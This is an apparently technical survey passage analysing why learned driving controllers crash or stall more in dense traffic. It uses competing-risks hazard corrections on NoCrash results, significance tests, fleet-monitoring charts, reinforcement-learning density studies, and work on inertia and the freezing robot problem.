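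The result also depends on how finely the analyst describes a situation. "Following a car" covers gaps of both 40 metres and 5 metres, and dense traffic has more of the short ones. Under that coarse label, the higher failure rate looks like a loss of competence, but an analyst who sorted the cases by gap might attribute the whole increase to exposure. A fixed controller with no random element always gives the same output for identical inputs, so if "situation" meant every pixel of every image so far, the analyst could find no competence effect at all. A useful description groups cases that a competent driver would be expected to handle equally well, such as the same bend at the same speed with or without parked cars nearby.

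Finer categories contain fewer crashes, so the estimates get noisier. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* points out that many methods of this kind give no confidence intervals, which is a serious gap when some situations contain only two or three failures.

### When the first crash ends the drive

NoCrash publishes how each drive ended but not a log of the situations the car met. The endings can still be used to correct for wall crashes that would have happened if the car had not hit another vehicle first. Statisticians call endings that exclude one another competing risks.

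The methods come mostly from medicine. Allignol and colleagues use a trial of a cholesterol drug in diabetic patients on dialysis. Of the 636 patients given a placebo, 243 had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiac death, while 129 died of something else first. Nobody can know how many of those 129 would otherwise have had a heart attack.

Allignol and colleagues recommend thinking of the process in two steps. First, the hazards of all the causes add up to a total hazard, which determines when a drive ends. Then, each cause's share of the total hazard at that moment is the probability that it ended the drive. Raising one hazard therefore lowers the number of failures from every other cause, because fewer drives last long enough to fail in those ways. *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling for estimation of the risk of the first disease among HIV infected men* describes this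 masking effect for competing illnesses.

If a controller's static collisions have a total hazard of 0.1 over a route and nothing else can go wrong, $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or 9.5%, of drives end in a collision with a fixed object. If traffic then adds a vehicle-collision hazard of 1.0, only $e^{-1.1}$, or 33%, of drives succeed. One in eleven of the failures is static, which amounts to 6.1% of all drives. Recorded static collisions therefore fall by more than a third, even though the controller's steering has not improved.

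To undo the masking, start from the share of drives that survive to point $t$ on the route. With $h(u) = \sum_j h_j(u)$ as the total hazard at point $u$,

$$S(t) = \exp\Big(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\Big)$$

The share of all drives that end through cause $j$ counts only the drives still under way at each point:

$$f_j = \int_0^T h_j(u)\,S(u)\,du$$

Now assume that each cause makes up a constant fraction $w_j$ of the total hazard throughout the route, so that $h_j(u) = w_j h(u)$. The integral becomes $f_j = w_j(1-S)$, where $S$ is the share of drives that succeed. Hence $w_j = f_j/(1-S)$. The total hazard over the route is $-\ln S$, and the part that belongs to cause $j$ is

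$$\text{hazard}_j = -\ln(S) \times \frac{f_j}{1-S}$$

In the example above, the formula turns the observed 6.1% back into 0.1.

The assumption of proportional hazards fails if, for example, static collisions cluster at the first bend and vehicle collisions near the end of the route. The formula would then overstate the static hazard, because most drives were still under way at the first bend and little masking took place. Timeouts also break the assumption, since they can only happen at the deadline. An analyst who has a record of when each drive ended doesn't need the assumption. The Nelson-Aalen estimator, which Allignol and colleagues describe, adds $1/n$ for each failure of the chosen kind, where $n$ is the number of drives still under way. For driving, distance along the route is a better time scale than seconds.

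Using a hazard to forecast what would happen without the other causes requires a stronger assumption. *Point estimation of certain measures in organizational demography using variable-r methods*, which applies the same mathematics to the ways jobs end, states the usual assumption that removing one cause leaves the hazards of the others unchanged. The record can't confirm this, because nobody observes the crash a car would have had later if another cause hadn't come first.

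### The correction applied to NoCrash

The next table gives the static-collision hazard per route for CIL and CILRS, calculated by applying the formula to the outcomes that Codevilla and colleagues published.

| Controller and conditions | Empty | Regular | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIL, training town and weather | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| CIL, new town, familiar weather | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.7 |
| CIL, new town and weather | 1.25 | 1.02 | 1.17 |
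| CILRS, training town and weather | 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.20 |
| CILRS, new town, familiar weather | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| CILRS, new town and weather | 0.056 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

CIL's steering seems to have been about equally bad at every density. In the new town, its recorded static collisions halved between empty and dense traffic, but the hazard hardly changed, so the apparent improvement was mostly masking. Counting dense-traffic timeouts as static collisions would raise the hazard under familiar weather only to 0.77, the same as in the empty town. Those outcomes may belong to another controller because of the apparent labelling error, but the new-weather row has the same pattern.

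However, the estimates for CIL in dense traffic are rough. It completed only 4 of 150 drives in the new town and weather, and the estimated hazard would have been about 1.4 with 2 successes or 1.0 with 8. Pooling routes of unequal difficulty also underestimates the hazard. If half the routes had a total hazard of 0.2 and half had 3, the average would be 1.6, but the pooled success rate of 43% would give only 0.83. This error probably grows as failures become more common, so the estimates could have missed a moderate rise in CIL's static hazard.

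CILRS's static hazard, by contrast, rose about fifteenfold in the training town, more than the tenfold rise in the raw count, because masking had hidden some of the increase. In the new town and weather, the raw share of drives with a static collision rose only from 5.3% to 7.3%, but the hazard more than doubled. That increase is based on 8 collisions in the empty town and 11 in dense traffic, so it could be chance.

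Exposure is unlikely to explain the fifteenfold rise, because the routes, walls and lamp posts were the same. Slower traffic keeps the car on the road for longer, which would matter if steering errors occurred at a constant rate per second, but the drives would have had to take fifteen times as long to explain the whole rise. If a situation is defined as a road and its fixed objects, CILRS handled the same situations worse in dense traffic, which is a competence effect.

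When situations are described in finer detail, whether the controller or its exposure has changed depends on what causes the rise in failures. If crowded images confuse the controller, the car would drift off even with its path clear. If the car leaves its usual line when it reacts to other road users, traffic may only be exposing an existing weakness in recovery. The expert in the demonstrations never overtook or changed lanes, so the controller had no examples of steering around an obstacle and back.

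A simulator could separate these explanations. The tester would restore the state a few seconds before each static collision, remove all other road users and let the controller drive on. If the car still collides, the cause is the position it had already reached. If it doesn't, the tester can put the other cars back, parked well away from its path. A collision then would suggest that the crowded image is the cause, since no other road user is forcing the car to react.

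### Did the mix itself change?

The hazards of individual causes can all rise while the failure mix stays the same. A chi-square test checks whether two mixes differ by more than chance would produce. For CILRS in the training town and weather, the published percentages correspond to about these numbers of failures, at 300 drives per density:

| Traffic | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Static object | Timeout | Total |
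|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 12 | 23 | 14 | 1 | 50 |
| Dense | 73 | 55 | 40 | 4 | 172 |

If the mix were the same at both densities, pedestrian collisions would make up 85 of 222 failures in each row. That predicts about 19 in regular traffic, against 12 observed. The test squares each such difference, divides it by the predicted number and adds the results over all eight cells:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{predicted})^2}{\text{predicted}} \approx 6.0$$

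With four causes and two densities there are three degrees of freedom, and a value this large or larger would arise by chance about 11% of the time. This is weak evidence that the mix of causes changed. The pedestrian hazard still rose about eightfold, the static hazard fourfold and the vehicle hazard threefold, so the result does not mean that traffic made little difference.

The test's result depends on how the failures are categorized. Only five failures were timeouts, too few for the chi-square approximation to be reliable in that column. Leaving them out barely changes the statistic but removes a degree of freedom, so the probability drops from 11% to 5%. Comparing pedestrian collisions with all other failures gives about 2%, but an analyst who picks that comparison after seeing the table has in effect run several tests and reported the one with the lowest probability. The categories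 therefore need to be chosen before the drives begin.

Small tests can miss real changes in the mix of failures. Pedestrian collisions made up 24% of failures in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. A study needs about 100 failures at each density to detect a difference of that size four times out of five at the usual 5% significance threshold. CILRS failed in a sixth of its drives in regular traffic, so collecting 100 failures there would take about 600 drives. In the empty town, where it failed in fewer than 3% of drives, it would take almost 4,000. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many failures and drives.

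### Repeated routes and training seeds

The chi-square test treats every failure as independent evidence, but the 300 drives at each density repeat the same 25 routes 12 times. One badly placed lamp post could account for a dozen static collisions. The rise to 40 such collisions for CILRS must involve at least four routes, but it might still come from a few awkward bends.

A standard correction divides the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of failures per route and $\rho$ measures how alike they are. In dense traffic $m$ was about 7. If $\rho$ were 0.2, which is only a guess, the 172 failures would carry about as much information as 80 independent ones, and the evidence for a changed mix would be even weaker.

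It is better to resample whole routes. The analyst draws 25 routes at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, and keeps every drive on each chosen route at both densities, so that routes stay paired across densities. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a range for the change in each cause's share. The method requires results for each route rather than totals.

More test drives do not remove differences between training runs, and the random seed alone can change the mix of failures. Codevilla and colleagues trained two CILRS controllers with the same design and data but different seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. In the same dense traffic, in the new town and weather, one controller hit more vehicles and seemed prone to rear-end collisions. The other completed more drives but also timed out more often, because it tended to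 stop when there was no hazard.

They also trained the same design 12 times and measured how much its success rate varied. When the network started from weights trained on ordinary photographs, they measured a variation of 4% in the empty town, 12% in regular traffic and 38% in dense traffic. Comparing training methods in dense traffic therefore requires more training runs per method than comparing them on empty roads.

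Results from hundreds of drives with one network apply only to that network. To make a claim about a training method, a study can train several controllers with it, test each at both densities and count each controller as one observation. If a study trains six controllers and the static hazard rises with density in all of them, the probability that all six would change in the same direction by chance is 1 in 32, even though this calculation ignores the size of the changes.

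### Watching a fleet over time

An operator with cars on the road sees failures one at a time and wants to know soon after the mix of failures changes. If the mix stayed the same for 20 weeks, running a chi-square test on each week's failures at a 5% threshold would have a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

Sequential tests allow for constant checking. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The operator specifies the normal mix $p$ and a changed mix $q$ that would be worth detecting. After each failure, with cause $c_n$, the running score is

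$$W_n = \max\Big(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{q(c_n)}{p(c_n)}\Big)$$

Each failure raises the score if the changed mix makes that kind of failure more likely, and lowers it otherwise. The score can't go below zero, so a long period without a change does not delay the response to a later one. An alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold.

With the NoCrash figures, pedestrian collisions might make up 24% of failures normally and 42% after the change. Each pedestrian collision then adds 0.56 to the score, and any other failure subtracts 0.27. At a threshold of 5, the test would take roughly 60 failures to detect the change. False alarms would be at least 148 failures apart on average ($e^5$), and in practice much further. A fleet that has a few crashes a year would take decades to record 60, so an operator would have to use more frequent events such as hard braking, though the mix of those events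 may not match the mix of crashes.

A test on the mix cannot detect a doubling in every kind of failure. The operator therefore needs a separate chart for each cause, comparing the number of failures with the number expected for the distance driven. For a period with an expected count of $\mu$ and an observed count of $x$, a chart designed to detect a doubling adds $x \ln 2 - \mu$ to its score, again with a floor at zero.

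Both kinds of chart also need a baseline that depends on traffic. If a fleet expands from suburbs into a city centre, a chart with a fixed baseline will raise an alarm even if the cars drive as well as before. Analysts can avoid this by calculating $p$ and $\mu$ separately for several density bands and using the values for the band in which each kilometre or failure falls. An alarm that remains after this adjustment is better evidence of a competence effect, though a change in how other people drive at the same density could still cause it.

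## Reinforcement-trained controllers in traffic unlike their training

Several studies have trained a controller by reinforcement learning at one traffic density and tested it at others. Their results depend on the traffic and on how the reward trained the controller to act when the road ahead is not clear.

### Why dense traffic strains these controllers

Shorter gaps leave less time to correct a mistake. In Yan and colleagues' highway simulations, the controlled car can drive at up to 10 m/s, while the surrounding cars start at 5 to 6 m/s. Suppose the controlled car is closing on the car ahead at 4 m/s. At the study's maximum braking of 6 m/s², it needs 1.3 m to lose that extra speed. It can wait 4.7 seconds before braking if the gap is 20 m, but only 0.9 seconds if the gap is 5 m. The controller picks an action every eighth of a second, so it has about 37 chances to start braking with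 the 20 m gap and 7 with the 5 m gap.

Many controllers also observe a fixed number of neighbours, because a simple network needs an input of constant size. The highway controller observes four: the nearest car ahead and behind in its own lane and in the adjacent one. Across two lanes, six to eight cars fit within its 50 m range at the study's lightest traffic level, and 13 to 20 at the heaviest. The controller cannot observe the second car ahead, whose braking will soon force the first to brake.

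The third problem concerns value estimates. A Q-network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Estimates for rarely visited situations get few corrections, and choosing the maximum favours whichever action the network happens to overrate. A controller that practised with gaps of 10 to 20 m may overrate "faster" at 5 m, and one such error can cause a crash.

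Controllers trained by imitation have a similar weakness. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows a behaviour-cloned planner failing behind a braking car because the moments before a stop were rare in its training data. A version trained through self-play slowed down and then steered around the stopped car.

None of the density studies discussed here changed one of these three factors while holding the other two fixed. The neighbour limit would be easy to test by letting the controller observe four, eight or sixteen cars in the same traffic. This limit cannot be the whole explanation, because the controllers in *DriveVLM-RL* receive a bird's-eye image with no limit on the number of cars and still fail more often in dense traffic.

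Unfamiliar traffic cannot fully explain the controllers' failures in denser traffic. In *Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Non-signalized Intersections*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained eight cars to cross a junction without traffic lights. They recorded no collisions at 150 vehicles per hour per lane and four at 300, even after retraining the controller for the heavier flow. Each learned car observed only its own position and speed. At the lower flow, the learned cars were often the only cars on the roads, but the higher flow brought more simulated human drivers, which the controller could not observe. These unobserved drivers may have contributed to the collisions, but heavier traffic also creates more chances to collide.

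### Highway driving from 8 cars to 44

Yan and colleagues trained their controllers at traffic level C, with 24 cars and gaps of 10 to 20 m. They tested the controllers at six levels, from A (8 cars, gaps of 20 to 30 m) to F (44 cars, gaps of 5 to 10 m), with 100 drives of up to 40 seconds in each condition. The simulator gave the controllers exact positions, so perception errors cannot explain the results.

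The plain Q-network, which learned from a reward for speed and a penalty for collisions, drove fast, and its safety fell more than any other method's as traffic got denser. Yan and colleagues plot the results for each density level but do not give the numbers, so the size of the drop is hard to state. Ten people who drove the same scenes in a virtual-reality simulator were also safer at some density levels than at others.

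The plain network drove poorly even in familiar traffic. It crashed in nearly every training drive on the two-lane road, and in a two-lane test whose density the study doesn't state, it completed only 8.6% of drives without a collision. Its decline in heavy traffic is therefore weak evidence of how a competent controller would handle unfamiliar density.

The study's own system stayed close to collision-free at all six levels. One network proposes speeding up, slowing down, holding speed or changing lane, and a rule based on safe following distances accepts or rejects the proposal. If the rule rejects it, a second network proposes one of the other three actions. If the rule rejects that too, a third network chooses between the two actions left, and if its choice also fails, the car takes the last one. A simpler method, which works down a single network's ranking until an action passes the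 rule, also had no collisions in the two-lane test, where the plain network had a collision rate of 8.6%.

The safe-distance rule uses the positions of the same four neighbours that the plain network observes. The plain network therefore had enough information to avoid most of its crashes, which points to bad value estimates more than to short gaps or missing neighbours. The evidence is only indirect, because the rule also changed what the other networks experienced during training.

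### Merging from a ramp

A car merging from a ramp has to find a gap before the ramp ends, while a car already on the highway can stay in its lane. In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave the ego vehicle a 70 m merge zone beside traffic with initial speeds of 17 to 27 m/s. They trained several algorithms at medium density and tested each in 400 drives at low, medium and high density.

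The table shows the number of failed drives out of 400, calculated from the published rates. The first figure in each cell is collisions and the second is other failures. Dueling DQN is a type of Q-network, while SACD and PPO learn a probability for each action.

| Algorithm | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling DQN | 2 + 2 | 2 + 21 | 5 + 47 |
| SACD | 2 + 1 | 3 + 7 | 4 + 18 |
| PPO | 3 + 0 | 7 + 2 | 1 + 1 |
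| Method of Li and colleagues | 2 + 1 | 2 + 0 | 1 + 3 |

The study's own method had a collision rate of 0.003 at high density and 0.005 at both medium and low density. These rates correspond to one crash at high density and two at each of the other levels, so they show no effect of density on collisions. Density had a clearer effect on travel time, which rose from 10.96 seconds at low density to 11.87 seconds at high density.

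The traffic density with the most collisions depended on the algorithm. Dueling DQN and SACD crashed most often in high traffic, but PPO crashed seven times in medium traffic and once in high traffic. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so PPO's result is weak evidence that it found medium traffic harder than high traffic.

The rise in failures other than collisions is too large to be chance. Dueling DQN failed in 4 drives at low density and 52 at high density, and only 5 of the 52 were collisions. In the other 47, the car failed to merge or took too much risk. A drive counts as a success only if the car reaches its goal with an accumulated risk cost below 0.5, and the cost includes moments when the car is on course to hit another vehicle or run out of ramp. A car that merged after a near miss could therefore count as a failure.

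Li and colleagues limited such risks by treating them separately from the reward:

$$\max_\pi J^R_\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C_\pi \le \eta$$

Here $J^R_\pi$ is the expected reward of controller $\pi$, $J^C_\pi$ its expected cost and $\eta$ the permitted cost. Training penalizes cost and increases the penalty whenever the controller exceeds the limit. A shield also predicts where each proposed action would lead and substitutes braking if it predicts a collision. With the cost limit alone, the controller had the same collision rate as the full method at each of the three densities, but it had ten other failures in high traffic instead of three. The shield and a change to the training targets thus seem to have reduced risky driving more than crashes.

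The density labels need care. The distance between successive cars is given as

$$d = d_s + \rho v$$

where $d_s$ is a safety distance, $v$ is the speed of the following car and $\rho$ sets the density. "Low" means $\rho$ from 0.5 to 0.7 and "high" means 0.8 to 1, but "medium" covers the whole range from 0.5 to 1. The controllers had therefore already met both other conditions in training, which was in effect a form of traffic-flow randomisation. The formula also makes gaps longer as $\rho$ rises, the opposite of what the labels suggest. The labels are probably right and the formula wrong, since every algorithm took longest to merge in "high" traffic.

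Li and colleagues ran one test with unfamiliar traffic, training a separate controller at each density and comparing their success rates. The controller trained in low traffic did best in low traffic, at 99.5%, while those trained in medium and high traffic did about equally well at every density.

### An empty town, 20 cars and 40 cars

*DriveVLM-RL* shows most clearly how the mix of failures changes, because each drive ends at the first collision and the remaining failures can be separated from collisions. The study trained its controllers among 20 cars in CARLA's Town 2 and tested them there with 0, 20 and 40 cars. It trained each controller with three random seeds and tested it on ten routes per seed, which gives 30 drives per controller at each density.

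The cells below show successes, collisions and other failures, in that order, calculated from the published averages. The other failures are drives in which the car got stuck or left its lane, which the study does not report separately.

| Controller | 0 cars | 20 cars | 40 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 27 / 3 / 0 | 12 / 18 / 0 | 6 / 24 / 0 |
| VLM-RL | 23 / 0 / 7 | 12 / 3 / 15 | 8 / 15 / 7 |
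| *DriveVLM-RL* | 21 / 0 / 9 | 17 / 6 / 7 | 10 / 9 / 11 |

The study's own controller succeeded in 70% of drives in the empty town, 57% among 20 cars and 33% among 40. ChatScene-PPO, which was trained with a reward for smooth driving, had the highest success rate of the three controllers in the empty town (90%) and the lowest among 40 cars (20%). With only 30 drives per controller at each traffic level, its lead in the empty town and its deficit among 40 cars could each be due to chance.

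The evidence that the two controllers failed in different ways is much stronger. Across the three densities, all 45 of ChatScene-PPO's failures were collisions, compared with 15 of 42 for the study's own controller. In the empty town, the study's controller hit nothing, and its nine failures came from getting stuck or leaving the lane.

Unfamiliar traffic density is not harmful in itself. All three controllers did better in an empty town than among the 20 cars they had trained with, although an empty town differs from the training traffic as much as a crowded one does.

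Much of the rise in collisions may come from there being more vehicles to hit. Dividing collisions by the average distance driven gives 4.7 per kilometre for ChatScene-PPO among 20 cars and 8.8 among 40. For the study's own controller, the rates are 1.1 and 2.4. Both rates roughly double when the number of cars doubles, as they would if the risk from each vehicle stayed the same. This assumes that the study also doubled the motorcycles and bicycles. The rate for VLM-RL, an earlier controller from the same team, rose sevenfold, from 0.7 to 5.0, which this explanation does not account for, although the first figure is based on only three collisions.

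In *DriveVLM-RL*, new roads reduced performance more than extra cars did. The study's own controller succeeded in an average of about 6% of drives in four towns where it had not trained. The imitation-trained CILRS showed the opposite pattern in NoCrash, with dense traffic reducing its performance far more than a new town did. Some of the unfamiliar towns in *DriveVLM-RL* have highways or several levels, which may account for part of the contrast, but the controller succeeded in only 3% of drives even in the simpler Town 1.

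### Crossing paths as a measure of interaction

The number of cars on a map includes many that the ego vehicle never has to deal with. *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) uses a measure closer to the actual difficulty, the number of times each vehicle's recorded path crosses another vehicle's. Its simulator recreates nine-second scenes that a Waymo car recorded on real roads, and learned controllers drive up to 20 of the vehicles in each scene. About a quarter of the vehicles had at least one crossing.

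As the number of crossings rose from zero to three or more, collisions increased sharply and the share of vehicles that reached their goal fell steeply. The study plots these trends but doesn't list the values. Across all vehicles, the reinforcement-trained controller reached its goal in 71.7% of cases and collided in 20.3%. Replaying the human drivers' recorded movements produced "collisions" in 4.9% of cases, mostly because of errors in the recordings, so not all of the 20.3% reflects bad driving.

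Counting crossings has a clear advantage over counting cars because a merge raises the count and a row of parked vehicles does not. But it can also count a car that merely follows another, and it leaves out two oncoming cars that both turn left without their paths meeting. Vinitsky and colleagues did not check whether it predicts failures better than a vehicle count. They also count hitting the edge of the road as a collision, so some of the collisions in the rising curve could be steering errors.

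Self-play at much larger scale has made failures far rarer. GIGAFLOW, presented by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues in 2025, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). That figure counts collisions and departures from the road together, so it doesn't show how common each was. The other cars in the evaluation were also driven by controllers trained through self-play. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such controllers can behave unlike people and may fail to coordinate with them safely. Testing a controller among copies of itself would tend to hide this weakness. The models trained for the 2026 study to reproduce GIGAFLOW's results did not perform as well.

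### Collisions or unfinished routes

Collisions grow with density more consistently than unfinished routes do. In *DriveVLM-RL*, collisions rose with each increase in density for all three controllers, while the other failures showed no common trend. Early crashes may mask some of the other failures. For the study's own controller, the hazard formula from the NoCrash analysis gives hazards of 0.36, 0.31 and 0.60 for other failures as the number of cars rises. The final increase is based on 7 and 11 drives, too few to establish a trend.

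Whether a study finds unfinished routes depends on its task. The two-lane highway test of Yan and colleagues has no destination, so a collision is the only way to fail. In a level C test where the controllers had to leave the highway by an exit ramp, the method that works down a single network's ranking avoided collisions in 99.7% of drives but took the exit in only 42.3%. At least 57% of its drives ended with neither a crash nor an exit. In *Nocturne*, a vehicle has eight seconds to reach its goal after a one-second lead-in. Vinitsky and colleagues note that without that limit, a vehicle could easily solve every scene by creeping forward.

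None of these studies breaks collisions down by type at each density. The highway, merging and junction studies report only totals, and in its density test *DriveVLM-RL* counts hitting a wall, a car or a pedestrian as the same event. The results therefore can't show whether heavier traffic leads to more rear-end crashes, more side impacts during lane changes, or both.

The reward has a strong influence on whether a controller crashes or fails to finish. ChatScene-PPO's reward penalises strong acceleration and abrupt steering, so an emergency stop costs it reward. This fits its record of never getting stuck and always failing by collision. The study's own controller learned from a reward that includes the factor

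$$f_{\text{speed}} = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{|v - s\,v_{\max}|}{v_{\max}}\Big)$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_{\max}$ its maximum and $s$ a safety score between 0 and 1 from models that compare images with text. If the score is 0.3, a stopped car receives 0.7 and a car at full speed receives 0.3. Slowing down in a scene that looks dangerous therefore pays, even if the car never gets going again.

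Controllers that differed only in their reward and, in some cases, their learning algorithm failed in very different ways in the same town with the same 20 cars. A controller with a bonus for speed averaged 24 km/h, crashed in half its drives and finished the rest. Another, whose only reward signal was a penalty for collisions, learned to stay almost still, so it crashed in 7% of drives and finished none.

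Removing the collision penalty made less difference. When *DriveVLM-RL* retrained its own controller without the penalty, success on the test routes went from 57% to 50% and collisions stayed at 20%. ChatScene-PPO's collisions went from 60% to 53%. Both changes are within the range of chance. Hitting another vehicle still ended the training drive and any further reward, so training still discouraged collisions. How strongly it did so depended on the expected reward from driving on.

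## Stopping, creeping and failing to restart

A controller that never moves has an almost perfect collision record. In *DriveVLM-RL*, the controller that would rank first on collisions alone hit nothing in 30 test drives, but it averaged 0.08 km/h and completed none of its routes.

Stalls have at least three causes, which depend on traffic to different degrees. A controller trained by imitation can learn that stopped cars stay stopped, and then fail to restart even on an empty road. A reward function can make standing still the best choice, especially where driving is dangerous. A planner that predicts other road users will hold their course can rule out every route as blocked, which happens only in traffic.

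### Stopped cars that stay stopped

Demonstrations show an imitation learner what the expert did but not why, so the learner can mistake something that accompanies an action for its cause. This error is called causal confusion. Suppose an expert waits 20 seconds at a red light. Codevilla and colleagues recorded ten frames a second, so the wait produces 200 frames. The expert stays still in 199 of them and pulls away in one. A controller that never uses the throttle at zero speed matches the expert in 99.5% of these frames without using the traffic light.

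Such a controller may stop for a good reason or by mistake, but in either case its zero speed then keeps it from restarting. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They counted a drive as an inertia failure if the car stood still and the controller commanded no throttle for at least eight seconds before the time limit. Not all timeouts are inertia failures, because a car can also time out by driving slowly or taking a wrong turn.

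Codevilla and colleagues trained controllers on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations, with four random seeds for each amount, and the share of drives that failed because of inertia grew with the amount of data. They argue that this happens because ordinary driving, including waiting, accumulates faster than the rare situations that would teach the controller something new. When they retrained the small network from the older CIL controller on the new demonstrations, it fitted little except the stretches where the expert was stopped at traffic lights.

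Removing the speed input would be a poor solution, because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving. CILRS keeps the input and adds an output that predicts speed, which encourages the network to use visual cues such as free road ahead. In the new town and weather, the added output raised the share of successful drives from 66% to 90% with no traffic, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. The gain was largest with no traffic, as expected if the output mainly prevented inertia failures, but the published figures don't break the gain down by cause.

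### Timeouts at three densities

At first sight, the NoCrash results do not support the idea that denser traffic causes more stalls. The appendix gives timeout rates in empty, regular and dense traffic for five controllers, each in four combinations of town and weather. The rate rises with each increase in density in only two of these 20 series, and falls with each increase in five.

The table shows three controllers in the new town and weather. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, leaves out drives that ended in a collision.

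| Controller | Traffic | Timeouts, % of all drives | Timeouts, % of drives without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS, 10 hours of data | Empty | 4 | 4 |
| | Regular | 6 | 10 |
| | Dense | 17 | 40 |
| CILRS, 100 hours of data | Empty | 42 | 43 |
| | Regular | 28 | 40 |
| | Dense | 37 | 75 |
| CIL | Empty | 9 | 28 |
| | Regular | 5 | 26 |
| | Dense | 4 | 60 |

The 100-hour version of CILRS timed out in 42% of drives in the empty town but only 28% in regular traffic. Crashes could explain much of this fall, since a car that crashes can no longer time out, and 29% of the drives in regular traffic ended in a collision. Suppose the cars were equally prone to stall at both densities and could crash only while moving. If they stalled at the start of the route, crashes would not have reduced timeouts. Crashes would have cut timeouts to 34% of drives if the cars stalled halfway, and to about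 30% if they stalled near the end. Crashes therefore account for at most about 12 of the 14 percentage points, and for about 8 if the typical stall came halfway. Chance could account for the rest.

In dense traffic, half of this controller's drives ended in a collision, yet the share that timed out rose again, to 37%. If the controller's tendency to stall had not changed, that many drives could have timed out only if the cars typically stalled within the first tenth of the route. Dense traffic more likely made the controller stall more often.

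The results for the other controllers are similar. In 19 of the 20 series, a larger share of collision-free drives timed out in dense traffic than in the empty town. This comparison is biased, because a car that stalls early avoids later crashes and is more likely to stay in the sample. The series also share controllers and routes, so they aren't 20 independent results. The 2021 study that introduced the "busy" level found that traffic in the dense setting often jammed, so some of the timeouts may not be the controller's fault.

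Traffic cannot explain the 42% in the empty town. The same controller timed out in 8% of drives in the empty new town under familiar weather, and in 1% in the empty training town under new weather. It timed out far more often only when both the town and the weather were new, which suggests that unfamiliar images were the trigger. It is unlikely to have timed out because it stopped for more red lights, since this version crossed lights on red more often there than the 10-hour version did (78% against 64%).

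The two CILRS controllers differed only in their seed, but one was prone to rear-end collisions and the other to timeouts. In dense traffic, the one that crashed more applied strong throttle much more often. A difference in how readily they accelerate could explain both patterns, but the controller that stalled more also completed more drives, so it did not simply trade crashes for stalls.

### Rewards that favour standing still

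A learner with no expert to copy can arrive at the same behaviour through its reward. *DriveVLM-RL* compared its own controller with several that barely moved. These are their test results in the town where they trained, among 20 cars:

| Controller | Reward | Speed (km/h) | Distance per drive (m) | Success (%) | Drives with a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL-SAC | −1 for a collision, otherwise 0 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0 | 7 |
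| LORD | Penalty for scenes that resemble a description of danger | 0.36 | 4.1 | 0 | 7 |
| VLM-RM | Bonus for scenes that resemble a description of the goal | 0.08 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| *DriveVLM-RL* | Safety score combined with speed and lane keeping | 14.5 | 187 | 57 | 20 |

TIRL-SAC's reward can never exceed zero, and a parked car that nobody hits already earns zero. Any movement that carries a risk of collision lowers the expected return, so staying still is optimal under this reward. LORD has a similar gap, because it discourages dangerous scenes but does not reward progress.

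Controllers that hardly move look safe when measured by collisions per drive but dangerous when measured by collisions per kilometre. TIRL-SAC had about two collisions in a total of 45 metres, or roughly 45 per kilometre, while the study's own controller had about one per kilometre. Neither measure describes a car that hardly moves well, so a benchmark also needs to report how many drives each controller finished.

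A bonus for finishing helps only if the learner can earn it often enough. Let $b$ be the bonus, $c$ the penalty for a collision and $p$ the probability that a drive ends in one. If every other drive reaches its goal and standing still earns nothing, driving is the better choice when

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

With a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 10, driving gives a higher average reward than standing still only if the controller crashes in fewer than one drive in 11. Early in training, the controller crashes far more often than that, so it may learn to stand still before it learns to drive.

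Denser traffic raises $p$ and should make standing still more attractive, but only if the controller is trained in that traffic. Adding cars during a test doesn't change what the controller has already learned. This may be one reason why failures other than collisions showed no common trend in *DriveVLM-RL*'s density test, which used controllers trained among 20 cars. A direct test would train the same controller with the same reward at several densities and compare how often it learns to stand still.

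### The freezing robot problem

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described a cause of stalling that does depend on crowding in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). They studied robots among pedestrians, but the argument carries over to a car waiting to merge. It has four premises:

1. The planner predicts where each of the others will go, with some uncertainty.
2. It assumes that they will go there whatever the robot does.
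3. It rejects any path on which the risk of collision is above a limit.
4. In a dense enough crowd, the predicted movements of the others cover every path.

The planner therefore rejects every way forward, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. If each other agent has a 10% chance of blocking a given path, independently of the rest, the path is clear 59% of the time with five other agents, 12% with 20 and 1.5% with 40.

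Trautman and Krause argued that more precise predictions would not be enough to prevent stopping, because even perfect forecasts of people who ignore the robot can leave no gap. They instead rejected the assumption that people ignore the robot. People in a crowd avoid collisions jointly, and each makes a little room for the others. A planner that predicts its own movement and everyone else's together can find paths that open up only when it starts to move.

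This reply is weak because other people may not reliably make room. A pedestrian can step aside, but a driver in a queue may have nowhere to go or may refuse to yield. If a planner assumes cooperation and doesn't get it, it will cause a collision or force someone to brake hard. The reply also can't be tested in log replay, because recorded cars never react. A controller that waits for a gap may therefore wait longer in replay than it would on a real road.

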